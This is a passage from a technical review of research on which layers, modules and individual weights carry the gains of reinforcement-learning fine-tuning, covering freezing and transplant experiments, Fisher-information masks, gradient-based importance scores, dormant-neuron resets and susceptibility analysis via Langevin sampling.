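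The tasks on a real robot arm were closing a pair of scissors and putting them in a box, inserting a screw into a nut, and cutting open a taped box. The starting policy succeeded in 14, 21 and 13 of 30 trials, respectively. After training in which a human operator stepped in when an attempt was going wrong, the policy with only layer 14 trained and the fully trained policy both succeeded in 30 of 30 trials on every task. That result is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 90%, and the two methods can't be ranked because both reached the maximum.

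### What freezing a region costs

In *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) reach a conclusion that seems to conflict with this. They studied 28-layer models that answer questions about images, and divided the layers into early (0–9), middle (10–18) and late (19–27) regions. In what they call a "Frankenstein-style" analysis, they froze one region at a time during reinforcement learning and separately built hybrids from the layers of different models.

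They used three scores, all percentages. The vision score is the share of questions that a model gets right with the image but wrong with a black image in its place. The alignment score is the share that it gets right both from the image and from a written description of the image. The reasoning score is accuracy on mathematics problems given as text.

| Model | Vision | Alignment | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
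| Before reinforcement learning | 34 | 21 | 26 |
| All layers trained | 33 | 29 | 34 |
| Early layers frozen | 35 | 31 | 36 |
| Middle layers frozen | 25 | 29 | 38 |
| Late layers frozen | 30 | 27 | 34 |

In Li and colleagues' experiments, a model trained with its late layers frozen gained as much in reasoning as the fully trained model. It gained six points in alignment, compared with eight for full training, a difference of about one standard error on a test of 500 questions. These results don't support their conclusion that freezing the late layers eliminates the gains from reinforcement learning. The results on three public benchmarks are no clearer. Freezing the late layers gave a lower score than full training on two of them and a higher score on the third, where full training had made the model worse than it was at the start. The training runs were also small, with a batch size of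 1.

The largest loss in the table is in vision, where the score fell from 33 to 25 when the middle layers were frozen. Full training had not improved vision, so freezing those layers seems to have let training do damage elsewhere rather than blocked a gain. The same run also had the highest reasoning score, which casts some doubt on update size as an importance measure, because the middle layers had the largest updates in the released models that Li and colleagues examined.

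*Fine-tuning Timeseries Predictors Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that freezing at least half of the encoder layers in a financial forecasting model consistently gave the best results with GRPO, which uses the group averages described earlier.

*Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports a more extreme case, in which the layers that process the screen in Atari agents were set to random values and never trained. At Pong, where a perfect score is 21, three such agents scored 14.1, 18.4 and 18.7, while three agents with every layer trained scored 14.4, 20.5 and 20.6. An agent can therefore play Pong well without training its visual layers, although it still needs them to see the screen.

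Freezing changed what the rest of the network learned. The next layer used 5, 7 or 11 of its 64 neurons in the frozen agents and all 64 in the others, so an importance score for those neurons would depend heavily on what had been frozen below them. Freezing also made learning more fragile. The frozen Pong agents needed randomness to be introduced into the game gradually, and frozen Breakout agents failed to learn when the full randomness was present from the start.

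### When the results would contradict each other

Training one layer can be sufficient even when learning in a whole region is necessary, provided the layer lies inside that region. Suppose that learning in the late region of a 28-layer model were necessary. Training only layers 0 to 18, together or individually, would then fail, but training layer 22 alone could succeed because it is in the late region. The two claims conflict if a layer outside the region is sufficient for the same model, task and training algorithm.

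This argument assumes that training more layers never gives worse results. That is only roughly true, since full fine-tuning did worse than training a single layer on some of the robot tasks.

On task 79, training any single action-expert layer produced a large gain, so no smaller region of that stack was necessary. Training the action expert wasn't necessary at all, because training the best single layer in the image-and-language stack also produced a large gain while the action expert stayed frozen. The robot study would be contradicted if π0.5, trained by the same method, made no progress on this task with its late action-expert layers frozen. Li and colleagues trained a different kind of model on different tasks, so their results could not contradict the robot study even if the effect of freezing had been as large as they say.

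If transplanting $A$ gives a high $T(A)$, then some weights for $A$ work while everything else keeps its starting values, so a solution exists that training $A$ alone could find. A low $T(A)$ is much less informative, because the trained weights in $A$ developed alongside changes elsewhere, and $A$ might have learned different weights if trained alone.

### Where a trained policy stores its gain

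*The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) transplanted parts of robot policies that had been trained without any freezing. The action experts in these policies turn random numbers into a movement by removing noise in a few steps. Timestep modules rescale and shift the network's activity according to which step it is on. In π0.5 they contain 28% of the action expert's weights, and their output does not depend on the camera images.

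Oh and colleagues singled out the timestep modules because, in one π0.5 policy, reinforcement learning visibly changed 70% to 95% of the weights in those modules and under 5% of the weights in the attention and feed-forward modules. They then reset one group or the other to its values from before reinforcement learning. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Policy and benchmark | Before training | Fully trained | Only timestep modules kept | Only attention and feed-forward kept |
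|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | 87.7 | 96.5 | 95.1 | 90.5 |
| π0.5, ManiSkill | 42.2 | 89.1 | 87.5 | 49.4 |
| π0.5, MetaWorld | 42.8 | 69.2 | 69.6 | 54.6 |
| π0.5, CALVIN | 61.8 | 87.7 | 87.0 | 62.7 |
| GR00T N1.5, LIBERO | 54.4 | 90.3 | 61.3 | 57.9 |
| GR00T N1.6, LIBERO-Spatial | 75.6 | 85.0 | 84.8 | 84.6 |

The same test gives different results on related policies. In π0.5, the timestep modules hold most of the gain on LIBERO and nearly all of it on the other benchmarks. In GR00T N1.5, training added 35.9 points, but the timestep modules alone keep only 6.9 and the other parts alone keep 3.5, so most of the gain requires both. In GR00T N1.6, either group alone keeps almost the entire gain, so the two are largely redundant.

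The π0.5 result also shows why finding where a policy stores its gain and finding which components can learn it require separate tests. When Jia and colleagues trained only the attention in layer 14, leaving the timestep modules frozen, the policy learned about as well as when they trained the whole layer. The two studies used different tasks and training algorithms, so the comparison is loose. Still, it suggests that the gain from reinforcement learning tends to be stored in the timestep modules when they are trainable, but can be stored elsewhere when they are frozen.

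Transplant results can be misleading because the new policy combines parts that weren't trained together. Oh and colleagues removed the four strongest directions from each update in the timestep modules. The resulting policy succeeded 22.6% of the time on MetaWorld, about half as often as the policy before reinforcement learning. A low score after a transplant may therefore mean that the parts don't work together, even if the transplanted part learned something useful.

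Li and colleagues built hybrids that have the same problem. For each of three publicly released training recipes, they took the models saved before and after reinforcement learning and combined their early, middle and late regions in every possible way. The table gives the change in points from the model before reinforcement learning, with the recipes in the order OpenMMReasoner, MMR1, Revisual.

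| Regions taken from the trained model | Alignment | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| All | +6, +8, +3 | 0, +2, +7 |
| Middle and late | +4, +5, +3 | +3, +1, +4 |
| Early and middle | +8, +4, +2 | 0, +4, +3 |
| Early and late | 0, +11, −5 | −5, +12, +7 |
| Early | +2, +10, 0 | −5, +19, +4 |
| Middle | +3, +6, +4 | +2, −4, +5 |
| Late | +3, +4, +2 | −5, +4, +3 |

Li and colleagues emphasize that only the middle and late layers together improve both scores under every recipe. But the early and middle layers come very close. They never lower either score, and their average gain in alignment is slightly larger (4.7 points against 4.0). These results are therefore weak evidence that the benefit comes specifically from the late layers.

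Some hybrids also score higher than both of the models they combine. Under the MMR1 recipe, the reasoning score was 60 before reinforcement learning and 62 after it, but 79 in the hybrid that took only its early layers from the trained model. Training raised the score by only 2 points, so the hybrid's 19-point gain can't be an improvement that the trained model stored in its early layers. The swap must have changed something else about how the model answers.

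### Choosing layers by how much they changed

If update size identified the layers that matter, we could use it to choose which ones to train. The clearest test of this used supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. In *Grow, Don't Overwrite*, Adila, Mazzawi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model and ranked its layers by update size. They then enlarged the feed-forward networks in the top-ranked layers of the original model and trained the added weights, leaving most of the old ones frozen. Enlarging the top 9 or 10 layers worked as well as enlarging all of them, with about half as many weights to train.

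This shows that some set of ten layers is enough, but not that the ranking found the right ten. Testing that would require a comparison with ten layers chosen at random, which Adila and colleagues don't report. This is a serious gap because random masks have succeeded in reinforcement learning. They did find that training benefited from more layers on a harder task, mathematical word problems, while on an easier one the extra layers mostly sped up early training.

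The closest equivalent in reinforcement learning gives mixed results. In *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models*, Ghosh, Bhargava and colleagues (2026) used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on to each matrix. They restricted training to the first two and last two layers, based on how much each layer's weights and activity had changed. The table gives the percentage of programming problems solved in one attempt.

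| Model and test | Before training | All layers | First two and last two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4B, APPS | 8.79 | 6.28 | 10.13 |
| Nemotron-4B, Codeforces | 3.33 | 2.30 | 2.83 |
| DeepSeek-7B, APPS | 10.23 | 10.58 | 10.80 |
| DeepSeek-7B, Codeforces | 0.76 | 1.70 | 0.76 |

For Nemotron-4B, training all layers made the model worse, and restricting training to selected layers undid some or all of the damage. For DeepSeek-7B, the restriction removed the whole gain on Codeforces, although that gain was only about two of 198 problems. Training fewer layers of any kind might limit damage in the same way, but Ghosh and colleagues do not report results for four other layers.

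It is also unclear why the outermost layers should be the right choice, since other measures point to different ones. Jia and colleagues had their most consistent results with layers about four-fifths of the way up. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) finds that GRPO reorganizes activity most around layer 12 of a 1.5-billion-parameter model and leaves the early and late layers comparatively stable. However, activity in a middle layer can change because weights in earlier layers have changed.

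The timestep modules are again the most encouraging case for choosing components by their updates. Oh and colleagues found that, on LIBERO-Spatial, applying LoRA to these modules alone generally improved the policy faster and reached a higher success rate than the standard choice, which leaves them out. At least for π0.5, the updates, the transplants and the new training runs are all evidence that these modules matter.

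Ranking layers by gradient size did less well in *When Gradient Importance Lies* (Sawant, 2026). The experiment used LoRA, which lets the experimenter choose the size of each layer's add-on. Sawant trained a small model on school mathematics with GRPO, measured the gradients in each layer, and repeated the training with larger add-ons where the gradients had been larger. Accuracy was 70.0%, compared with 74.5% with equal add-ons and 67.5% with the same unequal sizes assigned to layers at random. Each result comes from a single run tested on 200 problems, so the order could be chance.

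The random assignment produced a more robust finding, that a layer's share of the total gradient closely followed the size of its add-on, with a correlation of 0.97. Layer 10's share, for example, fell from 3.93% to 2.85% when it received a small add-on. Part of this effect is surely mechanical, because the gradient is summed over more weights in a larger add-on. But it means that a layer can score as important simply because the experimenter gave it a larger add-on.

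## Gradients and Fisher information

Gradients worked poorly for choosing layers in Sawant's experiment, but they have worked better for choosing which individual weights to train. They can rank weights in the wrong order when used to predict the effect of removing them.

### Sensitivity of the actions and of the return

Consider a policy with a single weight $w$ that either acts or waits, and acts with probability

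$$p = \text{sigmoid}(w) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w}}$$

At $w = 0$, the policy is equally likely to act or wait. The local sensitivity of the probability $p$ of acting is the derivative $dp/dw = p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at that point, so raising $w$ by 0.01 raises $p$ by about 0.0025. If acting earns a reward of 1 and waiting earns 0, the expected return $J$ equals $p$ and has the same sensitivity.

In a larger policy, the two sensitivities can differ widely. For example, changing a weight that affects whether a language model writes "therefore" or "so" may change its action probabilities a lot without changing its success rate.

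To measure how a weight affects all the possible actions, let $h_i = \partial_i \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the rate at which the log-probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$ changes with weight $i$. Averaging $h_i$ over the policy's own responses always gives zero, because probabilities sum to 1 and a gain for one response is a loss for others. Squaring before averaging prevents the cancellation. The result is the weight's diagonal Fisher information:

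$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[h_i(x, y)^2\right]$$

In the one-weight policy, $h$ is $1-p$ for acting and $-p$ for waiting, so $F = p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$, which is again 0.25 at $w = 0$. The full Fisher information is a matrix with an entry for every pair of weights. For a model with 1.7 billion weights, the matrix would have about $3 \times 10^{18}$ entries, so researchers usually compute only the diagonal.

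Fisher information also sets a limit on how much a small change can affect the return. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, start from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Changing weight $i$ by a small amount $\delta$ produces a divergence of about $\tfrac{1}{2} F_i \delta^2$ between the old policy and the new one. They then prove that

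$$|J_{\text{old}} - J_{\text{new}}| \le B \sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\, \overline{\text{KL}}}$$

where $B$ is the range of the reward, $H$ is the maximum number of tokens, and $\overline{\text{KL}}$ is the average divergence per token. With a pass-or-fail reward, 1,000 tokens and an average divergence of 0.00001, the success rate can change by at most about 7 percentage points. Low Fisher information therefore guarantees that a small change is nearly harmless, while high Fisher information leaves the effect on the return open.

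### Estimating the scores

Zhang and colleagues estimated $F_i$ by sampling one response to each of 800 mathematics prompts and averaging $h_i^2$ over the responses. For the gradient of the return, they used the group-average estimate described earlier, with eight responses to each of 300 other prompts, and kept the signs when averaging.

The order of squaring and averaging gradients matters. If two responses have gradients of +3 and −3, the average of the squares is 9, but the square of the sum is 0. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025) reports that popular software libraries square the summed gradient of a whole batch. If the responses are sampled from the policy itself, the cross terms between responses average to zero, so this method gives the right ranking on average, but with more noise. The libraries typically use the correct labels from a dataset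 instead, and then the cross terms may not average to zero.

A shortcut is to reuse the running average of squared gradients that AdamW already keeps. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) tested this on BERT-Large, an older language model, by keeping half of the fine-tuned weights and resetting the other half to their pretrained values. Using AdamW's average to choose which half to keep worked almost exactly as well as using Fisher information. In reinforcement learning, AdamW's average is a less direct substitute because its gradients include the reward. A prompt that the model always solves adds nothing to AdamW's average but still adds to $F_i$.

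### Why low Fisher information means a small gradient

The gradient of the expected return for weight $i$ is $g_i = \mathbb{E}[r\, h_i]$, where $r$ is the reward. Since $h_i$ averages to zero for each prompt, subtracting that prompt's average reward $\bar{r}$ changes nothing. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the average of a product, then gives the bound that Zhang and colleagues use:

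$$|g_i| = \big|\mathbb{E}[(r - \bar{r})\, h_i]\big| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(r - \bar{r})^2]}\; \sqrt{F_i}$$

The first factor is the signal scale, the typical distance between a reward and the average for its prompt. In the one-weight policy at $p = 0.5$, both factors are 0.5 and their product, 0.25, equals the gradient, so the bound cannot be tightened in general. If one weight has a hundredth of the Fisher information of another, its maximum gradient is a tenth as large.

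With a pass-or-fail reward, the signal scale for a prompt is 0.5 when half the responses are right, about 0.33 when one in eight is, and zero when all are right or all are wrong. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) gives this vanishing signal as one reason updates are sparse. But a small signal scale shrinks the gradients of all weights equally, so it can't explain why training changes some weights and not others, whereas differences in $F_i$ could.

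The bound also covers supervised fine-tuning, but its first factor then measures the mismatch between the example responses and the model's own. The factor becomes very large if the model would hardly ever have written the examples. This fits the earlier finding that training on unfamiliar responses changes many more weights.

A high $F_i$ does not imply a large gradient, as the "therefore" example shows. The bound applies to a single step, and AdamW's division weakens the link between a gradient's size and the size of the resulting step.

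Luo and colleagues rely on that link when they use a weight's total movement during training as a substitute for its Fisher information. They derive that the expected squared movement is proportional to $F_i$ times a coefficient that may vary between weights. The derivation assumes that each step is proportional to the gradient, but AdamW's division would cancel much of the dependence on $F_i$. Their method discourages further changes to the weights that moved most on earlier tasks, and it reduced forgetting in models of three sizes. Movement therefore seems useful for choosing which weights to protect, whether or not it closely tracks Fisher information.

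Zhang and colleagues also ask why $F_i$ is so small for most weights. They show that it sums a contribution from each token in the response. Each contribution is the variance, across possible next tokens, of the weight's effect on their logits, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. After "She drank a cup of", a weight that raises the logits of "tea" and "coffee" equally does not change the choice between them, so the contribution is small.

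To test this, they drew pairs of next tokens and compared the weights' effects on the two. The average variance was 22.19 millionths when they drew tokens from the model's own probabilities and 141.21 millionths when every token in the vocabulary was equally likely. They conclude that likely tokens have similar sensitivities. But the model's confidence alone could produce the same gap. If one token has a probability of 0.99, two draws give the same token at least 98% of the time, and the difference is then zero. Leaving out the identical pairs would help separate the two explanations.

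### Training only the high-Fisher weights

In Qwen3-1.7B-Base before training, the 1% of weights with the highest Fisher information contained 47.40% of the 1% with the largest gradients. That is about 8 million of 17 million weights, compared with 170,000 expected by chance.

Some of this overlap is probably an artefact of sampling. Random error in the estimated gradient tends to be largest for weights whose $h_i$ varies most, which are the high-Fisher weights. Even if every true gradient were zero, these weights would tend to have the largest estimates. Noise can also hide real agreement. In supervised training of image-and-text models, *On the Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared gradients from one example per class with gradients from the full dataset, and the top 0.1% of weights overlapped by only 33.2%. Two estimates of the same gradient can disagree about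 most of the top weights, so the 47.40% overlap is hard to interpret without knowing how much the gradient ranking varies between samples.

Training the selected weights is a more convincing test. Zhang and colleagues picked the highest-Fisher weights before training, froze all the others, and ran 1,000 updates with four training seeds. They did the same with two random masks of each size. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 22.65% before training and 56.41% after training every weight. The random masks' share of the gain in the table is calculated from their average accuracy.

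| Share of weights trained | Accuracy, Fisher mask | Accuracy, random masks | Share of full gain, Fisher | Share of full gain, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 49.65 | 23.21 | 79.98% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 51.41 | 23.90 | 85.21% | 4% |
| 0.5% | 54.00 | 26.42 | 92.87% | 11% |
| 1% | 55.03 | 31.07 | 95.90% | 25% |
| 5% | 56.01 | 47.59 | 98.82% | 74% |

Training about 1.7 million weights with high Fisher information did better than training about 86 million random ones. The selection used only the model's own responses to the training prompts, without rewards. The top 1% of weights was also fairly stable, with 73% of its initial members still in it after 1,000 updates of full training.

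Fisher masks also worked in on-policy distillation, where a student model generates responses and learns from the probabilities a teacher model assigns to them. Training the top 1% recovered 99.47% of the gain in average accuracy on a 30-problem competition test, while random masks of the same size produced no gain.

These experiments don't control for how the selected weights are distributed across the network. Zhang and colleagues selected the top weights across the whole network, so the Fisher masks may have favoured certain layers or kinds of module. A comparison with random masks that select as many weights from each matrix as the Fisher masks do would show how much of the advantage comes from choosing the right weights within each matrix rather than the right matrices.

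### Why the random masks did so badly

These results seem to contradict those of Adewuyi and colleagues, who matched full training using random 1% masks. The table compares the two experiments at that mask size. An AdamW step changes a weight by at most roughly the learning rate, so the farthest a weight can move is about the learning rate times the number of updates.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Adewuyi and colleagues |
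|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3, 1.7 billion weights | Qwen2.5, 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights |
| Learning rate, all weights | 0.0000005 | 0.000001 |
| Learning rate, random 1% | 0.0000005 | 0.0001 |
| Updates | 1,000 | 100 to 150 |
| Farthest movement, random 1% | About 0.0005 | About 0.01 |
| Random masks and training seeds | 2 masks, 4 seeds | 20 masks, 1 seed |
| Result of random 1% | A quarter of the full gain | Equal to full training or better |

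The number of masks and seeds can't explain the conflict. Zhang and colleagues' two random masks never differed by more than a point, and nearly all of Adewuyi and colleagues' 20 masks succeeded. Sparsity can't explain it either, because both groups tested masks of 1%, 0.5%, 0.1% and 0.05%. Rounding probably didn't cause the failures, because Zhang and colleagues stored the weights in 32 bits.

The learning rate is the most likely cause. Adewuyi and colleagues had to raise it as their masks got sparser, while Zhang and colleagues used the same rate for every mask. Their random masks were therefore probably undertrained, which would explain the steady rise from 2% to 74% of the gain as the masks grew.

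Older evidence from supervised fine-tuning supports this explanation. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*, searched for the best learning rate at each mask size. On a sentiment task with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the best rate was 0.000001 for training all the weights, 0.0001 for a random 1% of them, 0.001 for 0.1%, and 0.01 for 0.01%. Below 1%, each tenfold cut in trainable weights required a tenfold higher rate, and accuracy stayed at about 95% throughout. Sparse masks with low rates did badly but kept improving as training went on, so they had been learning too slowly.

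Xu and Zhang also explain why such high learning rates don't ruin the model. With fewer trainable weights, the training loss curves less sharply along the remaining directions, so larger steps stay stable. Larger steps are also necessary, because the nearest good solution within those directions is farther away.

Differences between the models, training data or batch sizes could still contribute. Rerunning Zhang and colleagues' random 1% masks at a learning rate of about 0.00005 would be a direct test. For a fair comparison, the Fisher masks would also need a search over learning rates.

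The results from Zhu and colleagues are consistent with this explanation. Their random mask did nearly as well as the selected one without a higher learning rate, as expected when 74% of the weights can still change. Fisher information therefore appears to identify weights that affect the policy a lot for a given change in their values. These weights are a good choice when the learning rate is fixed and low, but the policy can also learn the task through other weights.

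### A settled decision looks unimportant

The one-weight policy also shows a problem called saturation, which makes gradients fail as a measure of importance for acting. The sensitivity falls from 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ to 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 at $p = 0.99$, a factor of about 25, and the Fisher information falls by the same factor. But the weight matters far more at $p = 0.99$, where setting it to zero would bring $p$ back to 0.5 and nearly halve the return. At $p = 0.5$ the weight is already zero, so removing it changes nothing.

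A common correction multiplies the gradient by the weight. Removing a weight $w$ means setting it to zero, which changes it by $-w$. If the output were linear in the weight, it would therefore change by $-w$ times the gradient.

| $w$ | $p$ | Gradient | Gradient × weight | Actual fall in $p$ if $w$ is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.818 | 0.149 | 0.224 | 0.318 |
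| 4.595 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.045 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 0.00045 | 0.49995 |

The correction gives the right score of zero to the weight that does nothing, and a reasonable score at $w = 1.5$. But it underestimates the effect about tenfold at $p = 0.99$ and about a thousandfold at $w = 10$, so it ranks the most confident decision below the uncertain one. The sigmoid is nearly flat where the policy is confident, and the slope there contains almost no information about the steep part that removing the weight would cross.

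The size of the return's gradient can also reflect how much the policy has left to learn rather than how important each weight is. At a maximum of the return, the gradient is zero for every weight, including those the policy needs to work. A language model that solves every training prompt has reached this point, since its rewards no longer vary.

Saturation may already affect the Fisher scores of Zhang and colleagues' model. Over 1,000 training updates, its average Fisher information per token fell from 22.19 to 10.71 millionths while its accuracy more than doubled. A policy that becomes more certain of its choices would show this pattern, so the drop does not show that the model's weights became half as important.

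### Weights that multiply each other

A commenter on an online forum used a product of weights to argue that derivatives can get importance backwards. Suppose an input of 1 is multiplied by two weights, 0.1 and 10, to give an output of 1. Removing either weight reduces the output to zero. But the gradient for each weight is the value of the other, so the weight of 0.1 has a gradient of 10 and the weight of 10 has a gradient of 0.1. The smaller weight therefore scores a hundred times higher than the larger one, or ten thousand times higher with squared gradients, as in Fisher information.

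Gradient times weight fixes this case by giving both weights a score of 1, which is the actual loss from removing either one. This matters in practice because networks can represent the same function with differently scaled weights. In a network with ReLU activations, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves every output the same. The ratio between the gradients of the incoming and outgoing weights changes a hundredfold, but gradient times weight is unaffected.

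It does not correct for saturation. If the product were 10 instead of 1 and were fed into the sigmoid, both weights would score only 0.00045.

Scores for groups of weights bring another difficulty. *Damage-Aware Bandit Pruning for Vision and Language Transformers* (2026) gives two standard formulas for a component with weights $W_j$ and training loss $L$:

$$\text{Taylor: } \left|\sum_{w \in W_j} w \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\right| \qquad\qquad \text{Fisher-style: } \sum_{w \in W_j} \left(w \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\right)^2$$

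If two weights contribute +3 and −3, the Taylor score is 0 and the Fisher-style score is 18. The Taylor score is right if removing both weights would leave the loss unchanged, while the Fisher-style score shows that each weight matters separately.

In the product example, the raw gradient correctly identifies which weight to train. Raising the weight of 0.1 by 0.01 increases the output to 1.1, while raising the weight of 10 by the same amount increases it only to 1.001, so the smaller weight is the better one to adjust if steps are small and equal. This may be why Fisher masks do well in training even though the same scores can be misleading about which weights the policy depends on when it acts.

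### Neurons that have stopped learning

Gradients can also score neurons. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*, propose a score called GraMa to find neurons that have lost their ability to learn. The usual test for dormant neurons compares a neuron's average activity with the average for its layer. GraMa makes the same comparison with gradients:

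$$G_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lvert \partial L / \partial a_i \rvert}{\text{average of the same quantity over the layer}}$$

where $a_i$ is the neuron's activity and $L$ is the training loss. A neuron counts as inactive if its score is below a threshold, such as 0.01. The training procedure then resets it by giving it fresh random incoming weights and setting its outgoing weights to zero. The score takes little extra computation because training produces the gradients anyway.

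In a plain ReLU network, the two tests give the same result for silent neurons. A ReLU neuron that never activates has a slope of zero, so no gradient reaches its incoming weights. The proof needs the gradient on the neuron's input side because the gradient at a silent neuron's output may not be zero. An active neuron can also receive no gradient, so a zero gradient does not imply that a neuron is silent.

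Liu and colleagues give three reasons why activity is a worse guide in newer architectures. When several branches of a network merge, activity measured after the merge does not show what each branch contributed. With activation functions other than ReLU, an output near zero does not mean that a neuron has stopped working. Normalization layers rescale activity across a layer, which hides differences between individual neurons.

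They tested both scores on BRO-net, a branched and normalized network, in a task where a simulated dog learns to walk. Resetting by activity missed many neurons with small gradients and reset many with large ones. This comparison is somewhat circular because it uses gradient size to define learning capacity. The effect on performance is better evidence. On four simulated walking and standing tasks with four seeds each, resetting by GraMa produced higher returns than resetting by activity or not resetting. It also helped a policy built on a diffusion model and agents with sigmoid and tanh activations. But in the tanh agents, the share of inactive neurons kept growing despite the resets.

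Low scores also seem to last. Liu and colleagues followed 1,000 neurons that scored below 0.0095 early in training, and none later rose above that threshold. But GraMa can't detect a whole layer losing its gradients, because it divides by the layer's average. If every gradient in a layer shrinks a thousandfold, the scores stay the same.

GraMa measures a neuron's capacity to learn, not its present use. A tanh neuron stuck at its maximum output of 1 passes back almost no gradient, yet later layers may depend on the constant it supplies. Resetting the neuron sets its outgoing weights to zero, which would remove that constant. Liu and colleagues checked for this kind of damage in the walking dog by pruning the neurons that GraMa flagged during training. Performance fell only slightly, so most of the neurons that had stopped learning in that agent apparently contributed little to its performance.

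## Susceptibilities and the geometry around a trained policy

Gradients cannot rank a policy's weights at a maximum of the return, because they describe the policy only at its current weights, where they are all zero. Suppose two weights are both zero at the maximum, and changing one of them to $w$ lowers the return by $w^2$ for the first weight and $w^4$ for the second. Both gradients are zero, but a change of 0.3 lowers the return by 0.09 for the first weight and only 0.008 for the second.

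Real policies are less smooth than this. *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2022) varied one weight of a trained policy for a simulated humanoid and plotted the policy's performance. It notes that ending an episode when the humanoid falls adds discontinuities, which no derivative at a single point can describe. *Understanding the impact of entropy on policy optimization* (2018) argues that the shape of the objective would make policies hard to optimize even with a perfectly estimated gradient.

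In *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) instead average over many policies whose weights are close to the trained policy's. They then calculate, for each component, how this average responds to a small change in the task.

### Regret and complexity

The regret of a policy is the gap between its expected return and the best achievable one:

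$$G(\theta) = R_{\max} - R(\theta)$$

In the test environment, a mouse that reaches a piece of cheese on step $T$ earns $\gamma^{T-1}$. With $\gamma = 0.98$, a ten-step path earns 0.834 and a twelve-step path 0.801, so a two-step detour adds 0.033 to the regret.

Let $\theta^*$ be the trained weights. Elliott and colleagues give every nearby setting $\theta$ a probability that falls with its regret and with its distance from $\theta^*$:

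$$p(\theta) \propto \exp\left(-n\beta\, G(\theta) - \frac{\lVert \theta - \theta^* \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

In theory, $n$ is the number of rollouts observed and $\beta$ adjusts how much they count, but in practice the experimenter chooses the product $n\beta$, which is 1,000 here. At this value, a policy with 0.001 more regret than another at the same distance is 37% as probable, and one with 0.01 more regret is less than 0.005% as probable.

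The local learning coefficient measures how much regret the sampled policies add on average:

$$\lambda(\theta^*) \approx n\beta\,\big(\langle G \rangle - G(\theta^*)\big)$$

where $\langle \cdot \rangle$ is the average over the distribution. Ignoring the distance term, a single weight with regret $w^2$ has a coefficient of 1/2, however steep the valley is, and a weight with regret $w^4$ has a coefficient of 1/4. A high coefficient means that the policy depends on many precisely set weights, so it serves as a measure of complexity.

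The theory comes from a companion paper, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*. They prove that the probability concentrates where the free energy,

$$F_n \approx n\,G(\theta^*) + \lambda(\theta^*) \log n,$$

is lowest. The first term grows faster than the second, so a simple policy with high regret can win when $n$ is small and a complex one with low regret wins later. The switch comes when $n/\log n$ equals the gap in complexity divided by the gap in regret. With gaps of 200 and 0.1, that is about 20,000 rollouts. The actual training runs needed millions of rollouts to make such a switch, so the formula is a guide to the order of the stages and not to their timing.

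The proof also assumes that an optimal policy gets the best return in every rollout. This holds in deterministic environments, but not in most environments with chance events.

### Susceptibility as a covariance

To score one component $C$, Elliott and colleagues repeat the calculation with only the weights in $C$ free to move. The result is the restricted learning coefficient of $C$. They then make one starting state $s$ slightly more common, so that a share $h$ of episodes begins there. The susceptibility is the rate at which the component's average excess regret responds:

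$$\chi_C(s) = \frac{1}{n\beta}\, \frac{\partial}{\partial h} \langle O_C \rangle_h \Big|_{h=0} = -\,\text{Cov}\big(O_C,\; G_s - G\big)$$

Here $O_C$ is the excess regret $G(\theta) - G(\theta^*)$ with only $C$ moved, and $G_s$ is the regret when every episode starts in $s$. *Structural Inference* (2025) defined the same kind of score for small language models, using changes in the training text instead of changes in the starting state.

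Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, explain why the derivative of the average of $O_C$ with respect to a change in the task can be written as a covariance. Changing the task reweights the sampled policies. Those that do worse from $s$ than on average lose probability, and the others gain. The average of $O_C$ changes only if $O_C$ tends to be higher, or lower, in the policies that gain. The same samples can therefore be used for every starting state, without resampling for each changed task.

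### Estimating the scores

The sampling method is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which *Patterning* (2026) describes as gradient descent with added Gaussian noise. The estimate takes four steps.

1. Start at the trained weights and update them repeatedly by

$$\theta_{j+1} = \theta_j - \frac{\varepsilon}{2} \nabla\left(n\beta\, G(\theta_j) + \frac{\lVert \theta_j - \theta^* \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) + \sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\eta_j$$

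where $\varepsilon$ is the step size and $\eta_j$ is random noise. The gradient pulls the policy towards low regret and towards $\theta^*$, while the noise keeps it moving. Elliott and colleagues also rescale the steps for each weight, much as AdamW does. They took 6,000 steps per chain, saved every fourth policy, and discarded the first 500 of the 1,500 saved.

2. Run five such chains for each component, with all other weights frozen, and five more with the whole network free to move.

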